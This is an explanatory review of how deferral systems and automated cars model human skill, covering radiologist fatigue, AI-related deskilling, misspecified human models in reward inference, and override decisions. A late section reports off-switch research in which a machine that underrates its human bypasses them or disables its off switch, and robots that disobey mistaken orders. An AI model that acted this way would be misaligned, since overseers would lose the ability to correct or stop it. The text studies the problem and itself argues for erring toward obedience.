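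## Skill that changes with fatigue, inattention and lost practice

Systems like CoDoC estimate clinicians' skill from past records and then use the same estimate at all times. That is reasonable only if skill stays roughly constant. Tiredness can change skill within hours and lack of practice can change it over months. A driver's readiness can change within seconds if they pick up a phone.

### Fatigue in radiology

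In the workshop study by Alshabibi and colleagues, radiologists' specificity fell by 11 percentage points during the morning, returned almost to its early-morning level by the middle of the afternoon (81.39%), then fell to 73.95% towards the evening. The morning fall seems to show fatigue, but the afternoon recovery complicates that reading. The study found no clear effect of time of day on sensitivity or on a combined measure of accuracy. It also appears to compare different people at different times, since each radiologist was assessed once, and they were not randomly assigned to times. A third of the test cases were cancers, far more than in real screening.

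Results from real screening differ. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. Over the day, sensitivity fell slightly and specificity rose. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, used the same readings to study performance within a batch, a run of mammograms read without a break of 15 minutes or more.

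| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% |

These figures give a $d'$ of 2.83 for the 10th mammogram and 2.78 for the 300th, so the radiologists could tell sick from healthy almost as well at the end as at the beginning. The main change was in their threshold. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal scans may lead radiologists to expect another normal one. The radiologists also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds on the 10th mammogram to 23 seconds on the 150th, but this explained only about a sixth of the effect on cancers found. The true sensitivities are probably lower throughout, because the study counted a miss only when the other radiologist caught the cancer.

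A deferral program that measured skill by the share of correct readings would rate radiologists as improving over the batch. That share rises from 94.8% at the 10th mammogram to 95.9% at the 150th because nearly all the women are healthy, so the fall in false alarms outweighs the rise in missed cancers. The program might therefore send radiologists more scans just as they were missing more cancers.

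There is better evidence of a real loss of skill at the end of very long shifts. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their first reports had major discrepancies with the final ones in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. The review also describes a study of about 2.9 million examinations that linked longer and busier shifts to more major discrepancies.

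Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, found that radiologists rated scans as slightly more suspicious later in the day, whereas the Norwegian mammogram readers became less suspicious. The prostate effect was only 0.005 points an hour, and the patients scanned later may have been different. Still, a hospital can't safely apply a time-of-day correction from one kind of scan to another.

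### Detection without AI after using it

Researchers can study lost practice in colonoscopy because clinics can switch off the software that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

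The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation, changes in the patients and longer-term trends. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the adjustment can't cover everything, and the records didn't give a reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases.

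Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, reports that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, and may have paid less attention to each. The increase fits the study's own counts, which were 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, with and without AI, after leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

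Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI software was on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since this kind of software usually raises detection, something besides its absence was probably lowering the rate. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, but busier clinics or different patients seem at least as likely.

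The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, but the interval around the difference is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a more direct test in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

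| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, who most resemble the Polish ones, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval excludes a fall as large as the 31% in Poland. But the two studies measured different growths and used different software, and three of the less experienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI.

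On balance, the evidence that a few months of AI use destroys skill is weak. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and it would be surprising if their skill wore off in three months. They may have looked less carefully on days when the usual prompts were missing. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, conceded that the team couldn't tell whether doctors saw less or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. Neither study provides much evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start and never practise without it.

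### Deferring to someone whose skill changes

If a clinician's skill changes during the day, the best deferral rule changes with it. Mou and colleagues still compare the clinician's chance of being right with the machine's, but let the clinician's chance depend on the time $t$. Suppose a program has an 85% chance of being right about an X-ray. It should hand the X-ray to the radiologist at nine in the morning if she then has a 90% chance of being right, and keep it at five in the afternoon if her chance has fallen to 75%. If her chance stayed above 85% all day, tracking her skill would not change who reads this X-ray.

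They built two versions. The simpler one learns a separate deferral rule for each time step, such as the third case of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, a program that carries a running summary from one case to the next:

$$z_t = \psi(z_{t-1},\, f_t,\, c_{t-1})$$

Here $f_t$ describes the current image, $c_{t-1}$ records whether the clinician's last known answer was right or wrong, and $z_t$ is the updated summary. The function $\psi$, which the program learns in training, determines how much each new result changes the summary. The program computes a deferral score from $z_t$ and compares it with the scores for the possible diagnoses. After a run of wrong answers, the deferral score can fall, and the program then diagnoses cases itself that it would earlier have handed to the clinician.

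On chest X-rays, a deferral program that ignored time within the day had an average AUC of 0.792 over 14 findings, while the simpler version reached 0.837 and the recurrent version 0.836. With a fatigue pattern taken from an emergency department, the program that ignored time had an average AUC of 0.774, and the two new versions had 0.807 and 0.806.

The radiologist in these tests was simulated. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each first report matched the final one. They rescaled the pattern to the accuracy range of real radiologists, about 70% to 89%, and found that the changes were too small to affect the deferral decisions. They then amplified the changes until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The result shows that the method can follow a radiologist whose skill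 varies this widely, but it also suggests that a hospital may gain little from the method when skill changes only by ordinary amounts over a working week.

Mou and colleagues tested the recurrent version on real people's labels for photographs of everyday objects. Of 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 images, 18 became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half. The researchers picked three of these 18 and replayed their answers. The recurrent version got 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more images right than ordinary deferral, although the last gain could be chance.

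Most of the benefit came from knowing when each worker usually got worse. In the simulated version of the test, withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when a worker's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added no more than 0.58 points. A hospital with regular shifts might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple timetable of each clinician's usual performance.

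Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, count cases instead of hours. In their model, a person warms up over the first few cases and then declines along a curve:

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \bar\rho L)}}$$

Here $w$ is the person's accuracy, $\rho$ is the number of cases they have handled, $L$ is the length of the session, $\bar\rho$ sets when the decline is half complete, and $k$ sets how steep it is. In one example setting with a session of 100 cases, accuracy is 96% after 20 cases, 85% after 37 or 38, and 73% after 60.

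Only cases the program hands to the radiologist count towards $\rho$, so every handover makes the next one slightly less useful. The program therefore has to plan ahead. It might read a moderately difficult scan itself, even though the radiologist would read it better, so that she is less tired for harder ones later. Zhang and colleagues train the program by trial and error in simulated sessions, with upper and lower limits on the share of cases it hands over.

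Their program outperformed ordinary deferral methods, including with simulated experts that were not used in training. But the simulated experts tired in the way the model assumes. In the model, experts don't recover until the next session, whereas the trainee radiologists partly recovered around midday. The model also leaves out tiredness from work done outside the program, such as a night on call.

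*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) assumes no particular pattern of fatigue. Its program keeps learning while it is in use, and the set of available experts can change. After each case, the program receives feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right. If it sends a scan to one doctor, it gets no information about how another would have done.

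The paper proves an upper limit on the program's average extra loss per case, compared with the best single rule chosen in hindsight. Under its assumptions, this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. That is slow for a hospital where a radiologist's skill may change within a morning. The method suits frequent decisions with quick feedback better than screening, where the true answer may not be known for months.

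### When a recovery goes unnoticed

A program that learns from a clinician's results gets results only for the cases it hands over. If a radiologist does badly for an hour, the program stops sending her scans, so it has no new results to show that she has recovered after a break. In the recurrent version, the last known result stays in place, so an old mistake can keep counting against her. The program can still predict a recovery at lunch if it learned that pattern in training, but not one that comes at an unusual time.

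Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case just to collect feedback. The harm to patients depends on who gets these cases and how many there are. Suppose the program is right 85% of the time, while the radiologist is right 75% of the time when tired and 92% when rested. Handing her one random case in 20 while she is tired causes five extra mistakes per 1,000 patients. Handing her none once she has recovered causes 70 more mistakes per 1,000 than handing her every case.

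Despite this apparent advantage, exploration is slow. The program needs about 30 answers to tell, with 90% accuracy, whether a reader is right 75% or 92% of the time. If it hands over one case in 20 at random, collecting those answers takes about 600 cases. The program could therefore use random handovers to detect that a doctor has improved over several weeks, but they would usually be too slow to show that she feels better after lunch.

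To explore, the method in Dang and colleagues sometimes chooses at random among all available actions, which include the possible diagnoses as well as the experts. With ten diagnoses, two doctors and a 5% exploration rate, about 42 patients in every 1,000 would get a random diagnosis, and nine in ten of those diagnoses would be wrong. No clinic could accept this, so a medical version would have to explore only by asking doctors.

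There are safer ways to get the same information. The program could test the doctor on cases it is unsure about, because a wrong guess about her skill does little harm there. The hospital could also have her read some scans as a second reader, so that her answer alone doesn't decide the patient's care, or mix old scans with known answers into her work. Both of the hospital's options take up her time, which deferral was meant to save, but neither gives any patient a worse reader.

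### Performance records and the people in them

To track a clinician's skill from hour to hour, a hospital has to keep a running record of their mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and say the records should be used only for deferral decisions. They also want experts to be able to override the program. When it rates a doctor as unreliable, it takes over more cases, which reduces human oversight when the program itself might be wrong.

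The records would also be an unfair measure of performance. A deferral program hands over the cases that are hard for it, so a radiologist could read 95% of ordinary scans correctly but only 70% of the ones in her file. A colleague whose program handed over easier scans would look better. If radiologists knew that managers read the file, they would also have a reason to avoid difficult cases or to call disease on less suspicion, since managers tend to punish a missed cancer more than a false alarm. This would make the data less useful for deferral too.

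A complete ban on other uses is hard to defend, however, because a hospital could hardly ignore a record showing that a doctor was missing half of all cancers. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the hourly estimates quickly and investigate serious concerns with a separate test in which everyone reads the same scans. Research needs less personal detail. The Norwegian colonoscopy registry identifies doctors by an anonymous number, and the doctors in the trial by Pedersen and colleagues gave their consent. A deferral program can't use anonymous data in the same way, because it has to know who is on duty.

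### Handing control back to a driver

A Level 3 car faces a similar problem when it reaches its limits, but it has seconds to decide whether the person is fit to act. The handover goes through these steps:

1. The car detects that it will soon be unable to continue, for instance because a lane is closed ahead, and asks the driver to take over.
2. The driver stops what they were doing, looks up, and works out where the other vehicles are and why the car has asked.
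3. The driver takes the wheel and pedals, and the automation gives up control.
4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a fallback, such as stopping in its lane.

The time available depends on how far ahead the car can detect the problem. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s and detects a closed lane 300 m away. Braking gently at 3 m/s², it needs 150 m to stop, so it can wait five seconds for the driver. A longer wait would require harder braking, which is riskier for the cars behind.

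Takeover time alone can be misleading. A driver might grab the wheel after three seconds, well within the limit, but need eight to understand the traffic. Until then, the driver is in control without knowing whether the next lane is free. Assessing a takeover therefore also requires measuring its quality, such as whether the driver brakes too hard, drifts out of the lane or steers into another car.

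The car has even less evidence about its driver than a deferral program has about a radiologist, because the person produces no driving record while the automation is driving. The car has to rely on indirect signs. A camera can track where the driver is looking and how often their eyes close, and sensors can detect hands on the wheel.

Gaze and hand position are proxies for readiness. A driver can stare at the road while thinking about work, or rest both hands on the wheel while half asleep, and a driver who glances away on an empty road may already have seen everything that matters. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), who propose adjusting automation to the driver's state in *DEV*, accept that a driver's involvement can only be estimated. One option they discuss is a weighted average of signs such as drowsiness, distraction and mental workload. Another is to assess whether the driver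 has taken in enough information for the current road, however tired or busy they are. The second option is closer to measuring readiness itself, but the car would have to determine what the driver needed to see.

Their proposal scores the driver's and the car's shortfalls from 0 to 1 and combines them:

$$\text{cumulative deficit} = \text{driver's deficit} + \text{car's deficit} - 1$$

If the car has a deficit of 0.3 and the driver 0.5, the total is −0.2, so together they have more than enough capacity. If the driver becomes drowsy and their deficit rises to 0.8, the total is 0.1. The pair can then no longer handle the whole driving task, and the car should make a safety stop before that happens.

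This helps explain why the right moment to stop depends on both the car and the driver, but adding their scores is optimistic. Halin and colleagues assume perfect cooperation, and addition works only if each can supply what the other lacks. If neither has noticed a cyclist, their combined score is irrelevant. The proposal is also still purely conceptual, and the researchers leave open how to calculate the scores.

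Automating more of the driving can make the driver less ready. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) models a driver who divides attention between the road and a screen. The simulated driver becomes less certain about the road while looking at the screen, and looks up when doing so becomes worth more than finishing the task. When the car helps to stay in its lane, the simulated driver tolerates more uncertainty and looks away for longer. People driving on real roads showed the same adaptation. Someone who looks away because the car steers well may be less prepared for what the car can't handle, such as a pedestrian.

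Mou and colleagues cite a test-track experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity and reported more fatigue and mental underload in conditionally automated driving. In the workload model for radiologists, by contrast, a person stays fresh as long as the machine does the work. Applied to driving, that model would rate someone as fully ready after an hour of doing nothing. An expertise model for drivers has to allow skill to fall through inactivity as well as through effort.

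Treating the takeover request itself as a test can give better evidence of the driver's state. Halin and colleagues describe a proposal by Herzberger and colleagues to predict a risky takeover from the driver's first reactions to the request. A driver who looks at the mirrors is probably in a better state than one who only grabs the wheel. This information arrives when little time is left, so a car could instead make occasional practice requests on quiet stretches of road, much as a deferral program could hand over an occasional scan. But drivers who learned that some requests were only practice might respond more slowly to a real one.

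## What happens when the assumed skill is wrong

Any estimate of a radiologist's accuracy or a driver's readiness will sometimes be wrong. If the estimate only decides who acts, the harm has a simple upper limit. If a program uses it to infer what people want, the harm depends more on the kind of error than on its size.

### Sending cases to the wrong reader

Suppose a hospital believes that a clinician reads 90% of a certain kind of scan correctly, but the true figure is 80%. A program reads 85% correctly. The hospital sends the scans to the clinician, which on average leads to 500 more errors per 10,000 scans than if the program had read them.

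The same mistaken rating would do no harm if the program were right 95% of the time, because the program would get the scans anyway. It would also do no harm if the program were right 75% of the time, because the clinician would still be the better reader. The rating matters only when the program's accuracy $m$ lies between the clinician's true accuracy $c$ and the rated accuracy $\hat c$. The loss on each case is then smaller than the error in the rating:

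$$c < m < \hat c \quad\Rightarrow\quad m - c < \hat c - c$$

The same holds in reverse when a hospital underrates a clinician. If the hospital has also misjudged the program, the loss can approach the sum of the two errors.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves a related limit for deferral rules that a program learns from data. More cases reduce only part of the estimation error if the program is too simple to represent the true pattern of skill. An accurate estimate of skill can also go out of date, for instance as a clinician tires during the day.

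The limit applies to each kind of case separately, so a rating that is correct on average offers little protection. Suppose a clinician reads 92% of scans correctly for nine tenths of patients and 72% for the remaining tenth. Her average is 90%, and the hospital uses that rating for everyone. If the program is right 85% of the time for both groups, the hospital sends her every scan. Out of 10,000 patients, this causes 130 more errors than the best division of work. All 130 fall on the smaller group of 1,000 patients, whose chance of a correct reading is 13 percentage points lower than it could have been.

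*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* found that physicians' diagnostic accuracy was four percentage points lower on images of dark skin than of light skin. For board-certified dermatologists, the gap in their first diagnosis was five points. A hospital whose patients mostly have light skin would therefore overestimate its physicians' accuracy on dark skin if it used one average for all patients. Whether patients are then sent to the wrong reader depends on the program's accuracy, which may also be lower on dark skin. Hospitals have few published figures to use. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searched 3,724 articles and included only 16.

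Because some errors do more harm than others, counting errors can also greatly underestimate the harm. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and the hospital believes a clinician finds 90% of cancers when she finds only 60%. The hospital could easily make this mistake if nobody followed up the patients she cleared.

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, as the hospital rates her | 100 | 450 | 550 |
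| Clinician, in fact | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| Program | 150 | 630 | 780 |

The hospital chooses the clinician, who makes only 70 more errors than the program would have. But the clinician misses 250 more cancers, which the total partly hides because there are 180 fewer false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the wrong choice does as much harm as 2,320 extra false alarms.

### The wrong skill parameter

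Programs that infer goals from behaviour must also assume a level of skill. Under noisy rationality, which makes better actions more likely but not certain, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another equals the skill parameter multiplied by the difference in their value. If a doctor picks treatment A over treatment B 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1, so the implied advantage of A is about 1 divided by the skill parameter.

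| Assumed skill parameter | Implied advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 |

A doctor who picks treatment A 73% of the time and treatment B 27% of the time must see little difference between the treatments if the doctor is very reliable, but a large difference if the doctor is erratic.

If a program makes the same mistake about every choice, it scales all the differences in value by the same factor. A is still better than B, and the best plan for a whole course of treatment stays the best, because multiplying every reward by five multiplies every total by five. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, confirm that the parameter can be wrong by any amount without changing how the inferred rewards rank policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches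 the same conclusion, as long as the rescaled rewards stay within the range the program allows.

The scale of the inferred values starts to matter when the program compares them with a known cost. Suppose one unit of value equals one day in hospital, and A requires half a day of extra monitoring that the doctor did not account for. If the true parameter is 1, A saves a full day and is worth the monitoring. A program that assumes a parameter of 5 estimates the saving at a fifth of a day and recommends B.

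A wrong assumption about skill also matters when a program combines several people's wishes. Suppose two passengers share an automated car. One picks the faster route 73% of the time, and the other picks the smoother route 88% of the time. If the program assumes a skill parameter of 1 for both, it infers that the first passenger's preference has a strength of 1 and the second's a strength of 2, so it chooses the smoother route. But if the first passenger taps the screen carelessly and has a parameter of 0.2, that preference has a strength of 5, and the program should choose the faster route by 5 to 2.

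Even for a single person's choices, the rescaling argument applies only when the program has no other information. Most programs start with assumptions about which goals are plausible, and the skill parameter determines how quickly the person's choices outweigh them. In simulated navigation tasks, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that overrating a person's skill did more damage than underrating it (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022).

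A high skill parameter makes a slip look like evidence of a different goal. Suppose a doctor once picks a treatment that is 1 point worse than the alternative. A program with a parameter of 1 assigns this a probability of 27%, so it barely changes its estimate of her goal. A program with a parameter of 5 assigns it 0.7%, so it will probably infer that she had a different goal. If the doctor never slips, her true goal fits her choices at least as well as any other, whatever the parameter.

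Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when a good estimate is unavailable. They also tried fitting the parameter to seven real people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and chose between pairs of ready-made routes. Fitting improved what the program learned from the steering but made little difference for the route choices, which people got almost entirely right. To fit the parameter, the researchers asked people to pursue goals that the program already knew. That might work in a driving simulator, but it is hard to imagine asking a doctor to treat patients according to someone else's priorities. The advice to guess low also doesn't carry over to routing cases, where underrating a clinician can do as much harm as overrating her.

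### Mistakes that are not random

A program can do much worse if it treats a person's systematic mistakes as random. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that assumes good choices with some random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the program attributes her whole record to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A program that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

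Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this kind of error with simulated people whose true goals they knew. They took an ideal planner's calculation and changed one part at a time, such as how far ahead the person looks or how likely they think good outcomes are. When the program treated the resulting bias as random error, its conclusions about the person's goals were sometimes worse than its initial guess, which used none of the person's behaviour.

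A driving simulation confirmed the harm. In it, a driver wants to merge into the right lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead and cared a lot about speed left the road to pass the car in front, while those who planned seven steps ahead merged properly however much they cared about speed. A program that assumes far-sighted planning with random slips cannot explain the short-sighted drivers' behaviour well. It may, for instance, infer that they were content to leave the road.

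Surprisingly, when the program was given the number of steps each driver planned ahead, it could infer more about the goals of drivers who planned fewer steps. The four possible goals differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the program's uncertainty about the goal. Watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none, because those drivers behaved alike whatever their goal.

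The program may not need an exact description of the bias. In many simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed random error. Even a program that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on future rewards, did better than one that assumed random error. The researchers did not present these comparisons as part of the driving test, so a rough guess about a driver's planning is less certain to be good enough on the road.

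Adjusting the skill parameter is a weaker remedy. Ghosal and colleagues found that it helped with short-sighted people but not with optimistic ones, and that it often worked much less well than modelling the bias correctly.

### How much damage a small error can do

No model of a doctor or driver will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

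Even when a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, the model's inference about their goal can be badly wrong. For example, suppose that drivers who care little about speed have an odd preference for braking at exactly 2.31 m/s², and that the record contains one such braking. Because the quirk covers such a narrow range, a model that omits it is still almost right about how these drivers behave overall. But it misses the evidence that this driver cares little about speed. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions.

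The encouraging result limits the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of weights the person actually gives to each part of the goal, and $\tilde\theta$ is the list the program infers. $D$ measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. Because the limit applies to the squared error, cutting $D$ to a quarter only halves the largest possible error in the weights.

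The result requires that one set of weights fit the person's behaviour better than any other. It also requires the action probabilities to be strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ as the weights change. For example, if caring more about speed makes a driver less likely to stay behind a lorry, then caring even more about it must not make staying more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate log-concavity.

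Damage that grows in proportion to the error can still be large. Suppose a person with two available actions discounts the future at 0.98 per step, the program uses 0.99, and rewards never exceed 1. Hong and colleagues derive an upper limit of 200 for $D$ in this case. A model that gives each action a 50% chance, when the person always picks the same one, has a $D$ of only 0.69. The guarantee is therefore useless here, although the actual error may be small.

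The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds and on the Lunar Lander game, the program inferred a person's goal more accurately when it had a more accurate model of that person. This also held for a model of ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. But the program had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the pad. A doctor balances many considerations, so a program inferring a doctor's goals can be wrong in many more ways.

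Two years later, Skalse and Abate objected to both conditions. In most real problems, several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, and nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds. They also objected to measuring the distance between weights. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 on speed are very close, but the first describes a driver who wants to go faster and the second describes one who wants to go slower. They instead compared how reward functions rank policies.

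By this measure, the standard models give no guarantee, because an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred goal. An arbitrarily small mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about the effects of their actions, can do the same.

A program that infers a driver's reward from her behaviour can be far from the truth if it assumes the wrong discounting. Suppose her true reward includes 90 points for entering a lane and a loss of 100 points for leaving it one step later. If she values each step at 90% of the one before, the two cancel out and don't affect her behaviour. At 91%, they add up to a loss of 1 point. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, she would still behave the same way, but the loss at 91% would be 1,000 points. Because her driving is the same in both cases, a program that assumes 91% can't distinguish them,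 so its estimate can't be close to the truth in both.

These guarantees fail when the true reward function could be anything. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding strange reward functions might restore some of the guarantees, as long as the true function isn't excluded too. A hospital that knew what its doctors cared about would be in a better position than the theorem suggests. But the choice of which functions to exclude can be wrong, as the crashes of the simulated motorway drivers showed.

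*Inferring Transferable Rewards*, a later paper, covers an intermediate case, in which people's behaviour would make sense under a reward function close to their true one. What a program learns from them works in new environments about as well as their own behaviour would suggest, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The result doesn't cover Alice, because the goal that best explains her waiting is far from her real one.

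According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), programs that learn rewards from people still typically assume that people choose optimally or make random errors. Some newer programs flag behaviour that they can't explain. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses such behaviour to decide which pairs of options to show the person next. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of imperfect people assumed fixed behaviour. It studies people who are still learning, a description that would fit a trainee doctor better.

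A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper packet. A program that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, some mistakes about which options a person had cancelled out on average. The worst mistakes occurred when the program's list included a better option that the person didn't have and also left out some that she did have. Suppose a doctor on a night shift can only give an outdated drug or send a very sick patient on a long ambulance journey, and she gives the drug. If the program's list leaves out the journey and includes several better drugs that weren't in stock, the program may infer that she prefers worse treatment. Freedman and colleagues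 suggest that a list with too many options is safer than one with too few.

### Overriding a person rated as unreliable

A radiologist may object to a program's reading of a scan, and a driver may grab the wheel. If the system rates that person as unreliable, there is a real argument for discounting the instruction. Suppose a program is 85% sure that a scan is healthy, and a radiologist who is right 80% of the time calls it diseased. If their errors are independent, the chance of disease is

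$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} \approx 0.41$$

The program's answer is still more likely to be right.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version of this result in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their setup, a person gives a robot orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers what the person wants from all the orders so far. If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best inference does at least as well on average as always obeying, and over time it does better unless the person never makes a mistake. The more erratic the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn what they want.

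This argument depends on the model being correct. If the radiologist is actually right 90% of the time, the chance of disease is 61% and the program should defer to her, but a program that still assumes she is right 80% of the time will overrule her. Over all such scans, this lowers accuracy by five percentage points, which is within the limit set by the ten-point error in her rating. But the whole loss occurs in the 22% of scans where she disagrees with the program, on which accuracy drops from 61% to 39%.

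Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with faulty models. A robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot obey more than it needed to, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. A wrong skill parameter could change a robot's actions only if the robot also had prior beliefs about the person's goals.

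They suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing considerations. A robot that infers goals only from orders should be able to find a goal that explains almost any single order. It can therefore obey for a trial period and check whether a goal inferred from each order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the actions often differ, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, a robot using this check did better than one without it when considerations were missing, and equally well when none were.

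Research on off switches has found that a machine's behaviour similarly depends on how skilled it assumes the person is. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the off-switch game, in which a machine can act directly or let a fallible person decide whether to stop it. Suppose a good action gains one point, a bad one loses one, stopping scores zero, and the machine is 85% sure that its action is good. Acting directly gains an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 points. If the person is right 80% of the time, letting them decide gains an average of 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.65, so the machine bypasses them. If the person is right 90% of the time, letting them decide gains 0.75, so the machine does so.

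*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is fallible, the machine leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and an example in the paper shows that some uncertainty may not be enough. A machine that is overconfident or underrates the person may therefore disable the switch that the person could use to correct it.

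The best reason to let people override a system is that they are likely to object when its model has left something out. The radiologist may have felt a lump that the scan doesn't show, and the driver may have seen a child behind a parked van. The calculation for the scan treats the radiologist's objection as only as accurate as her average reading, when it may be much more reliable. If the system ignores objections and nobody follows them up, the hospital also loses the evidence that would show its rating of her is wrong.

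Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should, for now, "err on the side of obedience", but they don't think every instruction should count. A car going too fast in snow should let its owner take over, but a car shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. To prevent this, the car has to identify who is giving the instruction, which doesn't require a fine estimate of driving skill.

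If the radiologist really is right only 80% of the time, always letting her override the model lowers accuracy on these scans from 85% to 80%. A hospital could send disagreements to a second reader instead, but in this example that would be about 29% of the scans. A car rarely has time for a second opinion. It can warn the driver or ask for confirmation, but a driver who insists should probably get control unless there is direct evidence that they are asleep or incapacitated. A skill rating is a reasonable basis for choosing who reads a scan first, but a much worse one for dismissing an objection, because the objection may be the only sign that the rating is wrong.

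## How clinicians and drivers judge the machine's skill

A radiologist who dismisses a program's warning is also using an informal expertise model. She has a rough estimate of how often the program is right, and on which scans, and this determines whether its advice changes her diagnosis. A driver who looks down at a phone while the car steers relies on a similar estimate. A hospital can measure its program's accuracy precisely, but the advice helps patients only if the radiologists' own estimates are roughly right too.

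### Relying too much or too little
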